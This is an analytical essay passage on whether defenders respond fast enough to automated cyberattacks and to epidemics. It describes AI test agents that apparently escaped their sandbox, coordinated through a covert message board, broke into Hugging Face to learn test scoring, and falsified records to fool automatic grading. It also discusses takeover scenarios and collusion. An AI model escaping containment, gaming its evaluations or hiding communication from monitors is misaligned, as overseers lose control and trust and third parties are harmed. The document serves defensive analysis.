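The arrangement is weaker on speed. Member states and EU institutions must get an answer to a request within 48 hours, and the responders must then obtain access and learn the system. This is quick enough to help a ministry rebuild after an attack or remove an intruder who means to stay for months. An attacker who needs six hours to destroy the data and its backups, as in the earlier example, would finish long before the answer was due.

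## Do automated defences respond before automated attacks are finished?

In July 2026, AI agents went from running their first command inside a company's network to having administrator control of large parts of it in less than 13 hours. The EU reserve has far longer than that just to answer a request. Software speeds up defence too, since it can raise alerts, read logs and write repairs. But in the best-documented incidents of that year, most of the defenders' delay came before anyone understood what was happening, and they acted within hours once someone did.

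A security team spends little of its response time on movement, but it may have to find someone who is allowed to order a shutdown. Its response time therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to detect the attack, decide what to do, get authority to act, and act.

### Timing break-ins and repairs

Security firms measure how quickly an intruder spreads from the first machine they enter to a second one. CrowdStrike put the average for criminal groups at 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest case at 51 seconds. If a defender takes an hour to read an alert, the intruder will usually have reached a second machine by then.

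AI agents now do similar work outside the laboratory. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the security firm Sysdig recorded an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which an AI agent seemed to run everything after the initial break-in. The intrusion went from entry to copying a database in under an hour. This is a single case reported at second hand, and copying a database is a different milestone from reaching a second machine, so it doesn't show that agents are faster than skilled people.

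Attackers have also become quicker to use newly published flaws. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. For about 70% of the exploited flaws it tracked in 2023, attacks began before a patch existed. Most of this change came before AI agents could carry out such attacks.

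The best-known test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, competing systems searched large open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11. Submitting a repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

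These results are impressive, but performance depends heavily on the test. In early 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported that the best agents scored 22.3% on the patching tasks in the SEC-bench benchmark. They also warned that such benchmarks cover few kinds of flaw and rarely check whether a repair breaks something else. In October 2025, Google said that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects over six months, and that human researchers had reviewed each one first.

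Writing a repair often takes less time than getting it installed. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it examined in devices at the edge of their networks, such as remote-access gateways, and that the median repair took 32 days. If customers take a month to install a repair, they gain little when its author finishes in 45 minutes instead of a week, because the flaw is still open to an attacker on the fifth day.

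### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The July 2026 attack on it is unusually well documented because both Hugging Face and the company whose agents carried out the attack have published detailed timelines.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass, and some found a way to leave messages for one another on a server meant only for installing software.

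OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the tests were scored. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents active on the message board were working on this one target, although no human had ordered them to concentrate on it.

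Most of the times below come from OpenAI, but those for the agents' administrator access on 11 July and their last action come from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator control of OpenAI's software server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
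| 5 July, 19:50 | After the server fails, responders open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of machines |
| 12 July, 17:28 | Agents copy a private dataset of test material into OpenAI's environment |
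| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents take their last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents |

By these times, the agents took about six and a half hours to get from their first command to administrator access. OpenAI's figure is "under 13 hours", apparently because it counts until the agents had shown they could change the systems as well as inspect them. Hugging Face shut the agents out within 46 hours of the first command, but more than 20 hours earlier they had taken a private dataset they were looking for.

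The damage was small for an intrusion of this depth. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with the tests. The team still had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organisation, because it couldn't tell stray test code from malware.

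### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. If so, the detection came at least 32 hours after the first command on Saturday afternoon, and the attack ended at most 14 hours after the detection.

According to noze, several layers of monitoring software raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts weren't given a high enough priority, so nobody put them together in time. An AI system that sorts alerts eventually connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

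The volume of activity made it hard to follow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute that day. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys.

AI helped most with reading this log. Hugging Face says AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. But the commercial models the team tried first refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

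This is a problem for defenders who count on borrowed computing power, because Hugging Face had access to some of the best models in the world and couldn't use them for the task. It advises choosing and testing a model that can run in-house before an incident. An outside response team needs similar preparation, with contracts and dormant accounts set up in advance.

### Decision and authority at OpenAI

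OpenAI had much more warning than Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert within a day of the agents taking over the software server. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff then advised that the test didn't have to stop.

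Detection worked, at least partly, two weeks before the first command on Hugging Face's machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed and failed to act on warnings. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The French high command similarly misread the sightings in the Ardennes in 1940.

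OpenAI's next response was quick but too narrow. After the server failed, OpenAI took it offline and brought up a rebuilt one about five and a half hours after opening the incident. It closed the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the manufacturer, JFrog, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents' first three attempts to get through the new server failed, but within 47 hours of its coming online, other agents had found a different way out.

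Stopping the test on 27 June might therefore not have prevented the attack, since the tests that led to it started later. A decision to keep such tests switched off until someone understood what the agents had been doing would have prevented it. Nobody with the authority to make that decision had the information to justify it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see the significance of the message board.

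In a third episode, on 19 July, responders first acted more than five and a half hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. By 14:43 agents had begun reading 956 stored passwords and keys. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine through a recently published flaw that had not been patched there. An agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, and responders began stopping the tests three minutes later.

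Some of what the agents did that day was possible only because OpenAI had not noticed the earlier attack. On 13 July, agents had stolen a key that let them create administrator passes for the software server. Agents running a different model found the material left behind from that theft and used it to get back in.

Shutting everything down took much longer. OpenAI reported that all work involving this family of models had stopped by 23 July, but then found one more version running on 29 July. Its new response plan is meant to specify in advance who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

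### Which step was slow?

The three episodes can be divided at the alert or discovery that led someone to act.

| Episode | Time before that discovery | Time from discovery to action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software server, from 26 June | 9 days | 5.5 hours |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | at least 32 hours | at most 14 hours |
| The key stolen from OpenAI, from 13 July | 6 days | 5.5 hours |

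The first figure is larger in every row, and in OpenAI's two cases it is more than 25 times the second. This supports the view that defenders are slow mainly because they don't see the attack. But the nine days in the first row include the alert of 27 June, which staff saw, investigated and set aside. The slow step there was working out what the alert meant, so better sensors alone would not have helped.

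Movement hardly mattered in any of the cases, because responders could cut networks and stop programs remotely, and Hugging Face already had the hardware for its replacement model. But five and a half hours is long compared with the times CrowdStrike reports, so a defender that fixed only its detection problem would often still lose.

Attribution (identifying who is behind an attack) took longest at Hugging Face. The company shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the files OpenAI's agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder, which led the companies to realise they might be investigating the same attack.

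Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who was behind the attack, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off. OpenAI didn't know until 20 July that the agents had attacked anyone else.

Other incidents in 2026 took longer to become known. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least six weeks later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, in breaches dating back to April. Anthropic may have noticed the breaches before it disclosed them, so this case is weaker evidence of slow detection than the Medicare one.

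### What accidents during testing can't show

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. It spent its time exploring and copying. An attacker who wanted to wreck the company could have started deleting data as soon as it had administrator access, perhaps seven hours after the first command, and more than a day before the defenders noticed. The response was far too slow to stop such an attacker, even though the actual losses were small.

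The attack may also have been ending on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and they don't know why. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on the day Hugging Face cut the connection. A determined attacker would have kept its agents running, so the 46 hours don't measure how long a defender needs to defeat an attack of this size.

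Deliberate attackers would put more effort into staying hidden. These agents tried to falsify records of their own work, but mostly to fool the automatic scoring of their tests. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, which seems to conflict with the 7% figure unless the two refer to different records. On 19 July the agents reached material that included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. An attacker who used those first would be targeting the defender's means of detection, as the Luftwaffe did when it attacked radar stations in 1940 but failed to sustain the attacks.

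The tests may exaggerate the danger in some respects, because few criminals can run hundreds of copies of an unreleased model for days, with its safeguards off and at someone else's expense. OpenAI still expects others to build such groups of agents on purpose, and their attacks to be more sophisticated than this one.

The investigators' evidence has limits too. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long records. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they note wherever anything important to their conclusions is missing. Their remit did not include the company's response, so the account of what its staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI itself.

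Finally, the average delay before detection could be longer than these cases suggest, because they include only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

### Whom does speed favour?

Whether the same improvement in AI helps attackers and defenders equally depends on how much of each side's work a computer can do.

Suppose an intruder needs ten hours after the first alert to do lasting damage. The defender needs one hour to analyse the alert and three hours to reach a manager who can approve a shutdown, so the defender finishes six hours before the intruder. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster on both sides, the attack takes one hour, but the response still takes three hours and six minutes because the manager is no easier to reach. The same technology on both sides therefore leaves the defender two hours and six minutes too late.

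Withers also argues that AI could help attackers. Sophisticated cyberattacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which he thinks helps explain why they played a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. AI that could run a whole attack would remove this bottleneck and leave people less time to calm a crisis. Zhuo and colleagues add that agents can change their methods when they meet a defence, while many monitoring tools are built to recognise known attacks. They expect failures to spread through connected systems faster than people can respond.

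Withers grants that AI has so far helped defenders more, partly by letting them respond in real time. Lohn lists the time that attacks take as one of the defenders' advantages. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, argues that AI could help defenders more than attackers because defenders can impose delays and frictions. This advantage, which CSET calls "far from guaranteed", depends on AI doing defensive tasks reliably and on defenders keeping up with the faster discovery of flaws.

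In the example, the defender could impose a four-hour delay before any new administrator account starts working. The attack would then take five hours instead of one, and more computing power would not shorten the delay. The defender would win again, as long as the alert still came at the start. The delay would also apply to the defender's own staff, which is tolerable in an office but could be dangerous in a hospital.

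The other remedy is to let software cut the connection without involving the manager. This shortens the response to about six minutes, but a false alarm can then shut down a working system before anyone has checked it. Defenders are therefore most likely to accept this remedy where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

A delay protects only the path it is placed on, which gives a large group of agents an advantage over a small team of people. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster. For example, OpenAI's rebuilt server kept the agents in for only two days. OpenAI now recommends that companies use several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them, and have their own AI agents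 attack their systems continually to find the gaps first.

Experts disagree about how much the Hugging Face attack should change anyone's mind. OpenAI calls it "a critical shift in the security landscape". A panel reported by SANS was divided but did conclude that nothing in the attack was new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. The agents discovered flaws that nobody had reported, so "nothing new" is too strong if it refers to the flaws. But they made much of their progress inside Hugging Face by using stolen passwords and keys and an account with far too many permissions, which any company can look for in advance.

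The timeline partly supports the claim that attacks take time. More than six weeks separated the first unauthorised internet access in May from the first command at Hugging Face. Even in the last phase, the agents found working Hugging Face passwords on the morning of 10 July and needed another 30 hours to run a command there. But nearly all the earlier activity took place on OpenAI's systems, where Hugging Face could not see it. Hugging Face had no useful warning until 11 July, and the attack moved quickly from then on. In an ordinary attack, the attacker prepares on their own machines, so no defender would have had those six weeks.

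AI developers have one way to respond before an attack begins. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews risky commands before an agent can run them. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these tests itself, afterwards, on an attack it already understood, so they probably overstate how well the reviewer would do against an unfamiliar one. The method also works only where the agent's operator has installed it, and a criminal running a model on his own hardware has no reason to install it.

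## Which attacks defeat a defence that waits to respond?

An attacker who knows that the defender is waiting can plan around the reserve, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to beat its response team. Such an attacker can fake attacks on other fronts, strike the reserve itself, stay hidden until the damage is done, or cause harm that grows faster than anyone can respond. The defender can partly counter each tactic, but must do most of the work before the attack.

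### False attacks

Suppose k threats appear at once and look alike. Only one is real, and the reserve can meet only one. The defender has to guess, so it stops the real attack with probability 1/k. To be certain of stopping it, the defender needs a reserve k times as large. This model, with k equal to two, roughly describes how an imaginary army group kept German divisions near Calais in 1944.

Whether a decoy pays depends on its cost, c, and on what the attacker gains if the real attack succeeds, V. Going from k − 1 threats to k raises the attacker's chance of success by 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, which is 1/(k(k − 1)). The extra decoy is therefore worth sending if

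c < V / (k(k − 1)).

The first decoy is worth using if it costs less than half of V, the value of a successful attack, but each additional decoy raises the chance of success by less. If V is $1 million and each decoy costs $100,000, the attacker should present three threats. If each decoy costs $10,000, the attacker should present ten, and the defender stops the real attack only 10% of the time. An army can afford few decoys that need real troops, but a burst of suspicious logins costs almost nothing.

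Now give the defender a test that dismisses each decoy with probability d and never dismisses the real attack. The defender picks at random among whatever is left, and its chance of success becomes

(1 − d^k) / (k(1 − d)).

| Decoys the test dismisses | Success against 10 threats | Success against 100 threats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 90% | 65% | 10% |
| 99% | 96% | 63% |

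When a defence faces ten threats, a test that dismisses 90% of decoys helps as much as five or six extra response teams. *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (2024) studies a similar trade-off between information and strength, in a Lotto game where one side places its resources first and the other may learn about them before responding.

The attacker can respond to a better test by sending more decoys. If decoys cost $10,000 each and the defender has a 90% test, the attacker's best choice is 27 decoys instead of nine. The defender then stops the real attack 34% of the time, compared with 65% if the attacker still sent nine decoys and 10% if there were no test. The attacker's expected profit is about half what it would be without the test.

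In practice, a test also takes time and is sometimes wrong. If it leads the defender to dismiss the real attack one time in ten, the 65% falls to 59%. In the earlier example of the six-hour intrusion, the defender had only half an hour to spare, so an hour of checking would have lost the data.

Holding forces also help against decoys, because a defender can ignore any threat too small to beat the force already in place. The attacker then has to make each decoy look large, which usually takes more resources. The defender can also respond everywhere at once, if the response takes few enough resources. For example, a bank that can freeze ten accounts for an hour doesn't need to know which one the thief is using. But if the attacker's aim is to disrupt the bank, freezing the accounts causes some of that disruption.

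### Attacks on the reserve

A reserve kept in one known place is an extra front to defend. Suppose a defender has 20 units on each of ten fronts and 80 in reserve, and the attacker has 100. If the attacker can strike the reserve before it moves, and no other unit can come to help, 80 are too few. The defender needs 100 there, which raises its total from 280 to 300.

It may be easier for the attacker to disrupt the defender's command than to fight the reserve. In Normandy, two German armoured divisions lost about ten hours waiting for permission to move, although no Allied troops were holding them back. If only one office can release the reserve, an attacker can cause the same delay by cutting that office's communications. The defender can reduce this risk by naming deputies and issuing standing orders, but the more people who can send out the reserve, the easier it is for a decoy to fool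 one of them.

A computing reserve may depend on a single cloud provider. To survive the loss of any one of b equal providers, the defender needs b/(b − 1) times the capacity it plans to use. With two providers that means double the capacity, and with five, a quarter more. This protection depends on the providers being separate, because two that rely on the same login service or power line can fail together.

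Splitting the capacity doesn't help if every part of the defence runs the same AI model. Suppose a trick has a 1% chance of making a model treat an attack as harmless. The chance of fooling all of ten different systems with independent weaknesses would be one in a hundred billion billion, but for ten copies of one model it could be as high as 1%. The remedy is to have a different model to fall back on, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company.

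If the shared model is misaligned, the copies might also work together against the defender. Barten and Martin suggest cutting or guarding communication between AI systems to make collusion harder. That would also slow a reserve whose agents need to coordinate.

Recent cuts to public health funding show that a few budget decisions can weaken a whole reserve, even one spread across many laboratories in many countries. The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, found that cuts by the United States and other donors in 2025 had disrupted work on vaccines, treatments and tests alike. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the mission as dependent on "a small set of funders".

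Later that year, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of Ebola virus. In November, heavy fighting near a hospital in Ituri province trapped health workers in a maternity ward for more than 24 hours, and the World Health Organization (WHO) temporarily moved its Ebola team out of the area, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The fighting could have had this effect even if the fighters were not targeting health workers.

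### Attacks that stay hidden until they are complete

If an attack gives no sign until the damage is permanent, its completion time is zero, and no reserve is large or fast enough to prevent the damage.

In one of Barten and Martin's two takeover scenarios, an AI system becomes part of the economy, and perhaps of government and the armed forces, while hiding its aims. It gains control of factories and other physical resources, then disables human resistance in a single coordinated strike. By the time defenders see a reason to respond, the AI already controls much of what they would need to do so.

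The defender's best reply is to search without waiting for an alarm. Suppose an attacker's preparations leave traces on one system, and each day the defender inspects a random 5% of its systems and always recognises any traces there. The attacker has a 70% chance of staying hidden for a week, 21% for thirty days and 5% for sixty. If the attacker has to prepare on ten systems, its chance of staying hidden on all of them for even a week is about 3%.

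Hidden preparation is therefore risky for the attacker when it takes a long time or touches many systems, but only if it happens where the defender can look. Even then, defenders may find a trace and misread it, as happened in the incidents of 2026. If the attacker prepares on its own machines, the defender has to rely on protections set up before the attack, such as offline backups and locks.

The Bundibugyo epidemic, though not a deliberate attack, shows how far harm can spread before anyone recognises it. WHO received its first alert about an unknown deadly illness on 5 May 2026 and confirmed the cause ten days later, according to Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026). The virus was hard to identify partly because it differs from the Zaire type, which causes most Ebola outbreaks. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) describes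 a "critical detection gap" in GeneXpert, a widely used testing system.

The virus may have been spreading for nearly two months by then, according to BlueDot's *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). If cases were doubling every two weeks, as Imperial College London assumed in its main estimate that May, they would have grown about twentyfold in two months. The two-month figure is a company's estimate, and the early growth rate is uncertain, but even half that delay would have let cases more than quadruple at that rate.

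### Harm that outruns the response

Some harm spreads by itself once it starts, and an epidemic is the clearest example. If cases double every T days, they multiply by 2^(D/T) during a response that takes D days. The table shows this multiple for a vaccine that takes 100 days, if nothing else slows the spread.

| Doubling time | Growth in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 3 days | about 11 billion times |
| 7 days | about 20,000 times |
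| 14 days | about 140 times |
| 21 days | about 27 times |

The figure in the first row exceeds the world's population, so an epidemic that kept up this pace from a single case would be over before the vaccine was ready. COVID-19 did spread this fast for a while. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* reports that confirmed cases in the UK were doubling about every three days in March 2020, when the government's scientific advisers were assuming five to six days. Over 18 days, cases grow 64-fold if they double every three days, but only eightfold if they double every six. The error was easy to make at the time, because the 11 studies collected in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* gave estimates from 2.3 to 7.4 days.

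Even a response that needs no new technology can be very slow. European governments took an average of nine days to impose a lockdown after a death early in their COVID-19 epidemics. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* estimates that a typical epidemic grew more than tenfold in that time, although exactly three doublings in nine days would be eightfold growth.

The Bundibugyo epidemic was the first large test of the 100-day goal after COVID-19. When WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026, no vaccine against the virus existed and candidate vaccines had been through little animal testing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, activated six standing networks of laboratories and other partners within three days and issued its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India made enough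 vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days.

In the Bundibugyo emergency, researchers gave the first trial participants a dose of vaccine 80 days after WHO received its first report. This took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). A second vaccine entered trials on 4 August, but on 25 August, day 100 of the emergency, both were still in early safety trials and no vaccine had approval. It took more than six months for the first of them to enter a trial of whether it prevents the disease (AllAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026).

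Imperial College London (2026) estimated that 400 to 900 people had probably caught the disease by 20 May. WHO had counted 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths by 26 August, according to Bénin Web TV's *RDC : CEPI finance un candidat-vaccin contre Bundibugyo* (2026). A vaccine approved on day 100 would have met the goal but come too late to save those 2,786 people.

The official count of days also understates the defender's delay, because it starts only when an emergency is declared. If the virus had already been spreading for two months by then, even a vaccine on day 100 would have arrived more than 160 days after the first infection.

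Epidemics don't usually keep doubling at their initial rate. Cases grew from 400–900 to 5,794, a factor of about 6 to 14, far below the factor of 140 in the table for a 14-day doubling time. The true figure was probably higher, since many infected people never had a test. But the confirmed total then took 83 days to double again, reaching 11,613 on 17 November.

Growth had slowed before anyone received a vaccine outside a safety trial. Isolation, contact tracing and people's own caution probably slowed it, though case counts alone can't separate their effects. In late August, health workers began to receive Ervebo, a vaccine against the Zaire type, but nobody knew whether it protected against Bundibugyo.

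These ordinary measures act as a holding force. If cases double every 14 days instead of every seven, they grow 140-fold over 100 days instead of 20,000-fold, because doubling the doubling time reduces growth over any period to its square root. To have the same effect with a seven-day doubling time, the vaccine would have to be ready in 50 days instead of 100, which no plausible improvement in vaccine development would achieve.

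The holding force was not enough to end this epidemic. After more than six months, new cases were still appearing among people nobody was monitoring as contacts, according to the Associated Press's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026). By 30 November, the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

Most of the speed that CEPI did achieve came from earlier work on related viruses and on vaccine designs that researchers can adapt to a new virus. A vaccine programme is therefore partly fungible, like computing power that can run different software. As with computing power, getting permission sometimes took longer than the technical work. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) says that laboratories had the tests and survivor samples they needed, but lost time arranging agreements to move samples across borders.

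In CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* (2026), deputy head Aurélia Nguyen calls the outbreak a "real-world stress test" and denies that it shows the goal to be unachievable. That is fair, since the world is better prepared for some viruses than for others. But an attacker could deliberately release a pathogen for which little preparation exists. The attacker could also start with more infections. Starting with eight times as many would leave the defender three fewer doubling times to respond, or nine fewer days at the early pace of COVID-19. Preventing such a release, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, is worth far more than responding to it.

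### The many-to-one argument about AI takeover

Barten and Martin argue that AI could defeat a defence in much the same way as an attacker in the ten-front example. In outline:

1. Winning in any one of several domains, such as biological weapons or hacking, could be enough for an AI to take over.
2. Defenders therefore have to hold every such domain, while the attacker needs only one. Barten and Martin call this the "many-to-one" problem.
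3. Defensive AI has to obey the law, and a hostile AI doesn't.
4. A hostile AI might therefore win even if developers have learned how to build aligned ones.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 1 is an assumption. Barten and Martin support it with a hypothetical AI that escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again. They don't estimate how likely any part of this is, or show that people would give in to the threat.

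They also say that offence has often won historically because of the many-to-one problem, but cite no cases. Fighter Command had to defend many targets in 1940 and held. They rate domains from "strongly offense dominant" for biology to uncertain for the economy, and call these ratings speculative. The slow vaccine and fast epidemic of 2026 fit the rating for biology.

They do argue for the defender's legal disadvantage. A hostile AI could spread to any server it can break into and pay people with stolen money, whereas a defensive one would need permission. But they concede that the defender might have more money and staff, as well as public trust and help from the authorities, and they don't show which side gains more overall.

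Barten and Martin's own answer is the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect defences overlap so that one stops attacks that another misses. This fails if the defences share the same weaknesses, as copies of one model in a reserve would. The model also has to work separately in every domain where a successful attack would be enough for takeover.

A stronger reply relies on defenders reacting to failed attempts. Suppose there are ten such domains, and an AI has a 10% chance of winning in each. If it can try them all, it has a 65% chance of winning in at least one. But if it tries one at a time, and each failure gives the defenders a 50% chance of finding it and shutting it down for good, its overall chance falls to 18%. If the defenders catch it after 90% of failures, its chance is 11%, barely more than with a single domain.

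The AI in this example still needs only one success, but it can fail only a few times. Christiano's remark that a majority can simply stop a minority depends on the same limit. So does Barten and Martin's story of a rogue logistics AI, which passes its safety tests but whose network traffic and heavy use of computing power give it away. An AI that needs secrecy has to get past every monitor, and Barten and Martin simply assume that one of them would notice.

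Reaction does nothing against an AI that strikes in all ten domains at once, so the AI again has a 65% chance of success. It therefore matters a great deal whether weak AIs would try early. Barten and Martin think weak AIs might, and call such an attempt a "blitz". An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a poor chance now to none later. It may also misjudge its chances. Others have argued that a misaligned AI would avoid such gambles, in which case defenders would get no warning before a serious attempt.

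In the comments on the post, Seth Herd accepts that defences of this kind could work against AI of roughly human ability. He doubts that they would work against AI that can invent and plan far better than people, and expects them to provide "months to years" of safety. He thinks the only lasting solutions are probably to stop such AI from spreading or to have a benevolent one take control. He considers existing nuclear weapons the greatest danger, since an AI would not have to invent anything to use them. He mostly states these conclusions in his comment and refers to longer posts for the arguments.

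Barten replied that people disagree partly because they imagine AIs of very different strength and different routes to takeover. He hoped they might agree about a particular scenario even if they couldn't agree in general. Until then, he thought it made sense to plan both for attackers having the advantage and for defenders having it.
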